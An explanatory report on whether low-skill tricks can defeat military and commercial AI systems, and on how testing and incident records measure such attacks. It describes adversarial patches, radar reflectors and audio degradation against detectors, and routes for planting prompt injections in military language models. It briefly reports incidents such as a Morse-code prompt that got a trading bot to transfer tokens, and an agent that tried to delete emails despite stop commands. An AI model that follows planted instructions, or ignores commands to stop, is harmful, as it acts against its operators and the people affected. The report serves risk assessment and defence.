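In a more realistic test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had computed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models that would analyse the video.

Patches the team added to images with software reduced detection almost to zero, but printed patches had much less effect. From a height of about 100 feet, a printed patch could make a model detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared. The models could still detect the Jeep, so detecting a vehicle took less image detail than the patch needed to work.

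The 100-foot limit applies only to that camera and those patches. A stronger lens would show the pattern from further away. Zhang and colleagues still expect that an enemy hiding from high-flying aircraft would need patches at least as big as football fields, which would be practical only for targets that rarely move. They did not test this estimate, and they give no overall success rate for the printed patches. The models were also poorly suited to the task. Two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch.

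Despite these limits, the result suggests that an amateur with a printer would struggle to hide a vehicle, since experts with full knowledge of the models found it difficult to hide one. Similarly, road-sign stickers made by experts mostly failed against commercially available cars.

### Staying hidden on video

Video makes hiding harder because the model gets a new chance with every frame. Suppose that a patch fools the model in 99% of frames and that the camera records 30 frames a second. The model still detects the vehicle in 1% of frames, so the average time between sightings is

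1 ÷ (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3 seconds

If an attack fools the detector in 99% of frames, and each frame is independent, a vehicle filmed at 30 frames per second has about a 5% chance of staying hidden for ten seconds (0.99^300). The detector would spot it every 3.3 seconds on average, and at 30 mph the vehicle would travel about 150 feet between sightings. Zhang and colleagues consider that frequent enough for well-designed software to track it.

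The calculation treats the frames as independent, but two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the other. If the view changed enough for an independent detection attempt only once a second, the average time between sightings would be 100 seconds. The software also has to distinguish a single brief sighting from a false alarm. Hiding from video is therefore difficult, but probably easier than the 3.3-second figure suggests.

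### Corner reflectors against radar

The radar experiment used a much simpler trick, the corner reflector. This is a cheap object with three reflective surfaces at right angles. It bounces radar pulses back towards their source, so it appears as a bright spot in pictures made by synthetic aperture radar, which sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture. This kind of radar works at night and through vegetation, but people need a lot of training to read the pictures, which makes using AI for the task attractive.

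The team trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle. They measured its performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0% to 100% and reflects how well a model both locates vehicles and names them correctly. The model scored 57% on ordinary pictures and 32% when each vehicle had a one-foot-wide reflector at its centre. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the model on vehicles with reflectors, its score rose to 56%.

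Putting a reflector on a lorry takes no knowledge of machine learning, so this would be a level 0 attack if it worked outdoors. Zhang and colleagues only simulated it, by adding a calculated reflection to existing radar images. They also tested the retrained model on reflectors in the same central position as before, so a different size or arrangement might require more retraining. They expect that a large enough reflector could obscure a scene completely, but that would blind the radar rather than exploit the model.

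Reflectors are a poor way to hide, according to the RAND study, because they attract attention. A bright spot on a radar picture is probably a man-made object, and ordinary software can find it without AI. The US forces in the study's scenario could then send an aircraft with a camera to look. An enemy could instead scatter hundreds of reflectors over empty ground to waste the analysts' time. The study leaves out such decoys, partly because time and resources were limited and partly because its sponsor preferred to concentrate on hiding.

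### Static beats a sophisticated attack

In the voice experiment, two crude methods clearly beat an advanced one at preventing a model from identifying an enemy speaking over the radio. Using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, the team compared three ordinary changes to the sound with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds calculated noise too faint for people to notice.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
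|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate (the number of times per second a recording measures the sound) by 10% made identification much less accurate, although people could not hear the difference. Anyone with basic audio software could add static or lower the sampling rate without any knowledge of the model.

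The comparison is somewhat unfair to the advanced attack, because Carlini and Wagner designed it to make software transcribe speech incorrectly, not to disguise a speaker. It alters transcriptions very well, and RAND's team used it to make a model transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". An attack designed to fool speaker identification might have done better than static. Zhang and colleagues mention one, FAKEBOB, which works without a copy of the model. It succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air, though such tests are usually done in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

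The advanced attack also failed under realistic conditions. Playing the altered clips into a microphone and sending them by radio added enough noise to ruin the effect. In one radio test, even unaltered clips arrived with too much static for the software to transcribe, so a listening system like this could fail without any attack.

Crude changes are easier to detect than calculated ones. The team reduced each recording to two numbers that captured about 35% of the variation between clips, and plotted the results. Recordings with static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate formed separate groups, while the Carlini-Wagner clips were much harder to pick out. An army with a large collection of normal recordings could use this method to flag suspicious ones. It could also convert every recording to the same low sampling rate before analysis, which should weaken the most effective trick. But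 faulty equipment and bad reception also cause static, so an odd recording doesn't prove tampering.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calculated attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic papers imply, partly because cheaper and more practical methods exist. That is reassuring about attackers who compute gradients, but much less so about low-skill attackers, who could use the cheaper methods. The study also tested no real military system, and it is dated. All three models in the Jeep test, for example, used a design from 2015. Newer models may resist static or reflectors better, but the study can't show whether they do.

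### Combining sensors

RAND's team recommends combining several kinds of sensor because most tricks affect only one. For example, printed patches don't work against radar, and corner reflectors don't disguise voices on the radio.

How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the results. Under a majority vote, the system misses a target when at least two of its three sensors do. If the sensors fail independently and their chances of missing the target are a, b and c, the system misses it with probability

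ab(1 − c) + ac(1 − b) + bc(1 − a) + abc

Suppose that each of three sensors normally misses 20% of targets. The majority vote then misses about 10%. If a patch makes the camera miss 90%, the vote misses about 33%. Raising the alarm whenever any one sensor detects something would cut this to under 4%, but it would cause more false alarms. If each sensor wrongly reports a target in 10% of empty scenes, a majority vote raises a false alarm in about 3% of them and the any-sensor rule in about 27%. The any-sensor rule can therefore make targets harder to hide but also make the system easier to distract with decoys.

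Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber crash in Tempe, drawing on the official investigation. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three failed to correctly detect a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road at night, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

The software also failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path, because it kept discarding the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, it changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it treated the pedestrian as a new object. Uber later changed the software to keep the record, and investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

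Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems also keep a continuous record of each object and match new detections to it, whatever label the model gives them. Otherwise, a disguise that keeps switching the model's label for a vehicle between "lorry" and "building" could stop the system from tracking the vehicle, even if the model still detects it.

### Marines under a cardboard box

The best-known field test of a simple trick comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* takes its account from the defence analyst Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office.

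DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. A group of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to generate its training data. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. According to Root, the system detected none of the eight Marines who took part.

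The Marines clearly fooled an AI system in this case, and they used level 0 methods. The system had learned what people look like when they walk, and the Marines stopped looking like that. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a 2023 National Academies study for the US Air Force, explains that a model cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike its training data. Such a system may therefore treat a moving box as part of the background instead of alerting a person to check it.

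But the test also gave the Marines advantages. They knew what the training data contained because they had supplied it, and they were in no danger of being shot if they failed. Root could hear the two under the box giggling, so a human guard would probably have noticed them. The system was experimental, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023.

This well-known story is also only one official's recollection of one exercise, and there are no published data on how well the system detected people who walked normally. Even if the account is exact, a system that catches such tricks up to about 31% of the time could plausibly have missed all eight attempts. The story is good evidence that a narrowly trained detector can fail completely, but not of how often current detectors do.

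### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at Engels-2 air base with tyres covering their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres could break up the aircraft's heat pattern and confuse image-matching cruise missiles, which compare an infrared picture taken on approach with stored pictures. The article added that nobody knew how well the tyres worked. Image matching doesn't necessarily involve machine learning, since some missiles used it long before deep learning.

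The idea that the tyres fool AI comes largely from a September 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. Moore said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when it has tyres on its wings, and called this a "classic unclassified example". Moore did not mention Russia in that passage or describe a weapon that had missed.

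The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* later treated Moore's remark as confirmation of Russia's motive. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) cited Moore for the claim that Russia intended the tyres to confuse AI targeting software. Both may be right about Russia's intentions, but the remark supports only the claim that tyres cause problems for some models.

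The footage that The Moscow Times analysed comes from a Ukrainian attack on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service smuggled more than 100 cheap drones into Russia and launched them at air bases. The videos show drones approaching aircraft that had tyres on their wings. Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft. That figure has not been independently confirmed, but *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, concludes that the drones damaged and destroyed aircraft at four bases. Vialko's *Painted planes and tires couldn't save Russia's bombers* reports that a Ukrainian air force spokesman said tyres and painted decoys had failed to save Russia's planes.

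The attack shows that tyres don't stop every drone, but it is not a fair test of tyres against AI. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* describes the drones as combining AI with manual control, and a person watching live video can recognise a bomber under a layer of tyres. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that Ukraine used museum aircraft to train AI to recognise the bombers, but it is unclear how many hits depended on this. The security service also chose which videos to publish, so the footage might leave out drones that the tyres confused.

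### Painted planes and inflatable decoys

Russia has also painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones. According to The War Zone, both sides in the war use physical decoys, Ukraine more than Russia. Militaries used decoys against human observers long before AI, so if a missile hits a painted plane, a photograph of the crater can't show whether the painting fooled a machine-learning model, a simpler image-matching system or the officer who chose the target.

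Making a good decoy takes more work than applying paint. In August 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an enemy's algorithms would immediately reject an inflatable F-35. He wanted decoys that imitate a real aircraft's signals and the activity around it. An inflatable plane is level 0, but it takes specialists to make one that also fools radar and fits the routine of a working air base.

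Putting tyres on a bomber takes little skill, but only its owner can do it, whereas anyone can type a chatbot jailbreak. These tricks are cheap ways for an army to protect its own equipment, and they give an unskilled outsider little power over somebody else's weapons.

### How quickly can an army adapt?

A trick stays useful until the other side notices it and updates its models. RAND's retraining almost completely cancelled the effect of the corner reflectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect an attack to stop working soon after discovery. They estimate that a fix would take days to weeks to develop and that a software update could then reach the equipment within hours.

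People could take much longer to discover that a model has missed a hidden vehicle than that a decoy has fooled it, because only the decoy leaves evidence, in the form of a wasted missile. Zhang and colleagues think discovering a missed vehicle may depend on luck and on how often people check the models' output.

Moore doubted that the US military updated its models fast enough. If updating a model to handle tyres on wings takes six months, she argued, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and make the model fail again. Gregory Allen, who moderated the CSIS event, cited a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do. Moore described a US Central Command plan to test software that would let soldiers label new pictures and retrain a model without an engineer, but the trial had not yet taken place.

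Fast retraining would help against tyres and tarpaulins, but it could also give the enemy some influence over the training data if soldiers label pictures of whatever the enemy shows them. The National Academies similarly warn that camouflage and deception could poison data as well as hide targets from a finished model.

### DARPA's programmes and recent tests

DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against manipulated inputs. One of its products was Armory, a public testbed where researchers can try their defences against known attacks (DARPA, 2021). By March 2024 the programme was ending, and DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA called the defences "state-of-the-art", but the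 article gives no success rates. Turek's example of the threat was a computed sticker that makes a model label a tank as a school bus, which is a level 3 attack.

DARPA's next programme, SABER, is building a team to attack AI-enabled military vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. The official programme description, *SABER*, says that researchers have mostly tested attacks such as adversarial patches in well-controlled settings, and that the battlefield risks "remain largely unknown". This fits RAND's experience with the Jeep. It also means there is little field data to support either confident warnings or confident reassurance about military AI.

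According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the team will first attack driverless ground vehicles in four exercises over nine months, then do the same with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says that earlier work concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings, which an enemy can also attack. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asked whether fooling one sensor would be enough, mentioning a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA answered that the team would have to consider several sensors. These tests should therefore give better evidence on combined sensors than RAND could.

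That evidence may not be available for some time. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests.

*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes an October 2026 US Army test at Fort Knox of robots that can hunt targets and coordinate attacks. A robot that finds ordinary targets in an exercise might still miss one under a tarpaulin or attack a decoy. The Army could learn a good deal, at little cost, by doing what Root did and inviting soldiers to fool the robots.

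## What changes when armed forces use commercial language models?

When armed forces use a commercial language model to analyse intelligence, text written by an enemy or a stranger can influence a system that helps choose targets. An unskilled person could write such text but couldn't ensure the model would process it, and would rarely learn what effect it had. No attack of this kind on a military system appears to be publicly documented, though secrecy and weak testing mean the public might not hear of one.

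### Claude in the war against Iran

The best-known case comes from the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It used Claude through the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that combines military and commercial data and helps officers choose targets. Citing Pentagon data, Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes in total over 38 days.

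News reports support the number of strikes better than Claude's part in them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also reports more than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 after one month, but doesn't mention Claude. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's figure of 1,000 and attributes it only partly to AI. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven, but describes the work as analysing intelligence data.

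If a model only summarises reports, planted text has to mislead the analyst who picks the target. If the model proposes targets itself, planted text can influence the choice more directly. Public accounts don't establish how much Claude summarised reports and how much it proposed targets.

Claude is no longer part of Maven. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company lost in court that September. According to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026), the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. But this dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so the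 label is not evidence that anyone had tampered with the model.

Other commercial models have taken its place. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

### Where outside text could get in

An intelligence system has to take in other people's words, because collecting them is its purpose. Outside text could reach a language model in such a system by several routes:

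- **Open-source reports**, which in intelligence work means anything the public can read. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, include social media analysis among Maven's sources. Anyone can post on social media.
- **Intercepted messages.** Somebody who expects American forces to be listening can write a message for them to find.
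- **Documents.** A captured laptop or a supplier's file could contain hidden text, which reaches the model when a soldier asks for a summary.
- **Public training data.** Text planted on the web could enter a commercial model long before any army uses it.

The public descriptions of Maven don't say which of these sources Claude read, or what the software filtered out beforehand.

Planted text could contain a hidden instruction, such as one to leave a certain message out of a summary, or a false report, such as one of a missile launcher at a particular address. Human analysts often believed false reports planted by an enemy long before AI existed. A language model may make the problem worse because it can read far more than a team of analysts, so fewer people see the original text and notice that it came from an anonymous account.

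False material about a war zone can appear quickly. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that Google briefly added to Google Earth in July 2026, which let anyone generate fake satellite pictures. Within a day, fabricated images appeared of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Making one was level 0. There is no sign that the pictures deceived an intelligence service, but a system that collects public images of the war could well have picked them up.

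### The case against commercial models

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that a military system built on a commercial model inherits the model's weaknesses. Even if developers adapt the model with military data, jailbreaks and other manipulated inputs can still get past its training. Attackers can also study the original model, because the company sells access to it. Nobody can trace all the data and workers that went into the model, so nobody can rule out a planted backdoor. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may have to keep their models separate from commercial ones.

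The most convincing argument is that attackers can study the original commercial model. RAND's attackers had to train a substitute when they didn't have the target model, but someone who wants to mislead Maven can practise on ChatGPT for the price of a subscription. The practice would be imperfect because the military version may have different training, instructions and filters.

An army's choice of model affects how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks. The same collection of attacks that produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on the public version of Grok 4.5 produced none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Khlaaf and colleagues' claim that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing models therefore looks too strong in 2026. However, a model that resists jailbreaks may still follow planted instructions.

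The evidence on training data is weaker than it first appears. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an audit by the research group DFRLab, which found that the number of English-language items from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in the web archive Common Crawl grew from 37 to roughly 40,000 in the year to November 2025. DFRLab also got Meta's Llama 3.1 to reproduce a Russian disinformation article about biological laboratories almost word for word. But Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before that growth, which therefore can't explain the result. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily rely on it when analysing intelligence. In the experiments where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, the models were much smaller and the backdoor's effect was harmless.

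*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) adds that AI companies have replaced the strict methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones. Engineers who build critical equipment start from a failure rate that society accepts, then have to show that the equipment meets it. In one common scheme with four levels, the least demanding allows a safety device to fail 1% to 10% of the times it has to act, and the most demanding allows 0.001% to 0.01%.

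Language models are a long way from the stricter levels. In Anthropic's benchmark, expert prompt injections succeeded against the most resistant model in 2.0% of cases within 15 tries, a rate that would put it in the least demanding level. The comparison is rough, because the scheme wasn't designed for an opponent who looks for the input most likely to cause a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets a strict standard, such as failing less than 0.01% of the time, would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. A computer could run that many in a few days, but writing enough realistic and varied attacks would be much harder.

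Toh and Ayoub worry that commercial companies train their models outside the military's cybersecurity, where an enemy could interfere with the training. Their most concrete example is a September 2025 Army memo about an AI-enabled battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. The memo found "critical deficiencies" that exposed the system to insiders, outside attackers and leaks, because the Army could not control what users saw or did. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately. The memo is good evidence that a real military system was insecure, but the flaws were in ordinary access control, and the memo does not describe an attack.

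Military-only models would solve part of the problem. The developer could choose the training data and the workers, and attackers would have no public copy to practise on. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that such models would still make mistakes and could leak their training data. The models would also have to read the enemy's messages, so prompt injection would remain possible. Toh and Ayoub propose only that Congress set up a commission to study whether separate models would reduce the risks.

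### The case for adoption

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Supporters of rapid adoption can also point to protections that a public chatbot lacks.

Closed networks are the most effective of these protections against an unskilled attacker. The military runs its intelligence models on classified networks, so an outsider can't open a chat window and paste in a jailbreak. If planted text took over a model there, the model would have trouble sending secrets to an outside website. But the military still has to import intelligence from outside, and planted text can come in with it.

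Limiting what a model can do also makes it harder to attack. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work, couldn't read an inbox or run agents, and said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But because the platform can't read an inbox, an email with hidden instructions reaches the model only if somebody pastes it in. This protection may not last. The official thought the Pentagon intended to add such features, and a photograph with the article shows sailors at a training session on building agents in July 2026.

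Security clearances make users less likely to attack the model on purpose, but they do little against indirect prompt injection, which doesn't need a dishonest user.

Human review is harder to judge. US targeting doctrine requires officers to identify a target positively, estimate the harm to civilians and get legal advice before a commander approves a strike. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that officers can do this properly at Maven's speed. The programme says it has reached 5,000 targets in a day, or one every 17 seconds. The time available to check each target depends on the number of reviewers, which isn't public. If 100 were on duty around the clock, each target could get almost half an hour of one reviewer's time. At the stated goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, that would fall to six minutes.

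Experience with other automated systems gives some reason for concern. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision, although officers put the error rate at 10%. Lavender is not a language model, and the Israeli military disputes parts of this account. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also warns that analysts have to know when to question a machine's recommendation.

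A US strike on the first day of the Iran war hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not a discrete AI error, while O'Connor describes reports that also blame over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Neither account suggests that anyone planted the information, but if nobody caught an outdated record before the strike, a false record planted by an attacker might also go unnoticed.

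Reviewers can catch something a language model made up more easily than something it left out, just as they can catch a decoy more easily than a hidden vehicle. If the model reports a missile launcher that isn't there, an analyst may find the error by checking recent pictures, but nobody checks a message that the model left out.

The harm from falling behind is hard to measure. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react". But O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in November, so a shortage of targets does not seem to have prevented a US victory. Speed could matter more against a stronger opponent, and even Kane and Chaudhry want the military to adopt AI quickly, provided that somebody tests it.

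### What an outsider could reach

The table compares an unskilled outsider with a hostile state that wants to mislead a military language model.

| Route | Unskilled outsider | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Typing to the model | No access | Could recruit a cleared user |
| Open-source reports | Can post text or pictures, without knowing whether anyone collects them | Can use many accounts and move real vehicles to support a false story |
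| Intercepted messages | Can take part only if US forces happen to collect that person's messages | Can send false messages on channels it knows the US monitors |
| Documents | Can send a file and hope that somebody gives it to the model | Can leave files for troops to capture, or tamper with a supplier's |
| Training data | Can publish text and hope that a developer uses it | Can publish on a huge scale for years, or place someone at a contractor |

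The outsider's main problem is the lack of feedback, as in data poisoning. Someone who posts a false report about a war zone usually never finds out what happened to it. A state may be able to see whether missiles hit its decoys and change its methods accordingly. It can also make several sources agree, which matters if analysts look for confirmation before they trust a report.

In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. That variety gives some protection against an attacker who has practised on a single chatbot.

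Kane and Chaudhry, Toh and Ayoub, and Khlaaf and colleagues describe no attack on a language model in military use, though all of them would have good reason to cite one. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare or unsuccessful, because armed forces keep their failures secret and a successful attack could look like an ordinary mistake. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. Without that record, investigators would struggle to pick out the errors that an enemy had caused.

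### Who tests the models?

The Pentagon has invited people without AI expertise to look for faults in language models, though not in a targeting system. In January 2025 its AI office announced the results of an exercise on military medicine, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three models as medical advisers and as tools for summarising clinical notes. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The exercise suggests that ordinary users can find many problems, but a biased answer to a medical question is weak evidence of how a model would handle a planted message.

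Khlaaf and West object to calling such exercises "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, the term means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI companies often use it for the much narrower task of getting a model to produce harmful text. A model could refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still follow an instruction hidden in an intercepted message. DARPA's SABER programme comes closer to the cybersecurity meaning, but its planned exercises involve vehicles and drones.

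The offices that might run such tests have weakened. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's main weapons-testing office roughly in half in May 2025. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models. A separate office for responsible AI began developing clearer tests in spring 2026, then lost staff. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee, but by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

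Companies have filled part of the gap. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon relied on Scale AI, one of its language-model suppliers, to develop a framework for testing military uses of such models. A supplier may know the technology better than anyone in government, but it also has a commercial interest in the result.

Testers' workload is also growing. The January strategy requires the military to adopt new leading models within 30 days of their release. If each of the eight approved companies released one every three months, testers would have 32 to check a year, or about one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to test every new version for vulnerability to prompt injection and for invented facts.

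Kane and Chaudhry write that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in a 2024 evaluation, compared with 84% for human analysts. Toh and Ayoub, citing Bloomberg, report that the objects were tanks and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. These results are for image recognition two years before the Iran war, so they don't measure how well Claude, ChatGPT or Grok reads intelligence reports.

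Security professionals share some of these concerns. Between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 Americans who work on national security, 87% of whom had served in government. Asked to rank the three greatest threats from AI, 72% included misuse by adversaries, 51% automated disinformation and 39% security weaknesses in AI systems. In written answers, several said that the government couldn't test AI systems independently.

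The survey is useful as a record of opinion among people close to the subject, but it didn't measure how often attacks happen or succeed. The team recruited respondents through professional networks, which probably favoured people already interested in AI risk. The survey also received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and employs Chaudhry, so its support for Kane and Chaudhry's argument about testing is not entirely independent.

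## How often do these attacks happen, and how much harm have they done?

Nobody knows how often people attack AI systems with simple tricks. Public records contain few confirmed attacks. Most did little damage, although a few involved large sums of money. These records can't be used to calculate a reliable rate, because many victims stay silent or never notice an attack, while the press covers pranks that harmed nobody.

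### What the databases count

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, where anyone can report harm or near harm from an AI system in use. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 1,366 incidents in the database as of March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. By mid-November, the database's numbering had reached 1828.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into ten themes, and most of the incidents are not attacks on AI. The largest theme, with 27 incidents, was scams that used AI to deceive people, for example with cloned voices. Only 11 incidents concerned agents and cybersecurity, and some of those were accidents. In one accident, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop.

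At least three of the 11 were attacks on an AI system:

- A user of the social network X reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code that got a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.
- Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled people to take over high-profile Instagram accounts.
- A petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu.

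Attacks that use Morse code or hidden text require no knowledge of machine learning. Only the first entry's title includes a sum of money, and the final loss may have been smaller than the amount the bot transferred.

Three incidents in 148 is about 2%, but this figure doesn't measure the share of AI harms that attackers cause. At least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched the local news for more. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

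The growth of the database also calls for caution, because some of the recent entries describe old events and more people use AI every year. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The database added more entries from May to July 2026 than the 108 that Atherton listed for the three months to January.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor based on news articles. It listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. One recent entry was a Dutch company's lawsuit against OpenAI over training data, which involved no attack. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the rise in the total probably reflects greater press coverage.

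Some collections use "incident" even more loosely. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) analyses 7,714 incidents. Of the 6,639 it could classify, 6,297 came from databases of software flaws. A flaw is evidence that an attack may be possible, but not that anyone has carried one out.

### Researchers and real attackers

MITRE's list of case studies, now part of a catalogue called ATLAS, specifically covers attacks on AI. The cases come from research papers, news reports and contributions by companies and researchers. The list had 15 cases in September 2022 and 33 in October 2025, and the training company EC-Council reported 57 in 2026.

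The list has always mixed criminals' attacks with researchers' tests, although EC-Council calls all 57 entries "real-world". MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced labels that help to separate the two. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. Readers can now filter the catalogue by these labels (MITRE, 2026). The labels don't show how often anyone has used a technique, because they apply to the technique as a whole and one real incident is enough for "realized".

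Raff, Benaroch and Farris looked for real attackers case by case in the 2025 conference version of their 2023 paper, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They started from MITRE's list and added some widely cited papers, then dropped cases without independent details and cases that relied on human effort alone, such as the abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Eight cases remained, and criminals had made money from an attack in only one of them. Most of the others were academic experiments or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company concerned, such as the bias in Cylance's antivirus software.

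The one profitable case was the Shanghai tax fraud, in which the fraudsters used animated photographs. Raff and colleagues write that they obtained $77 million, but that figure is roughly the face value of the false invoices, so the state's real loss could be much smaller.

The eight cases are weak evidence about how often low-skill attacks succeed, because most low-skill attacks rely on human effort and the study left such attacks out. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of computed attacks.

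### Asking the people who run the systems

Surveys can find attacks that never reached the press, but the one that NSCAI cited in 2021 didn't cover attacks that organisations had suffered. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft about how they protected their models and which attacks they feared. Three had the right tools. It is fairer to count them out of 25 organisations than 28, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer about their tools.

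Ten organisations chose data poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that organisations may fear poisoning because the prank on Tay is so well known. If so, that incident influenced companies more than years of academic papers did.

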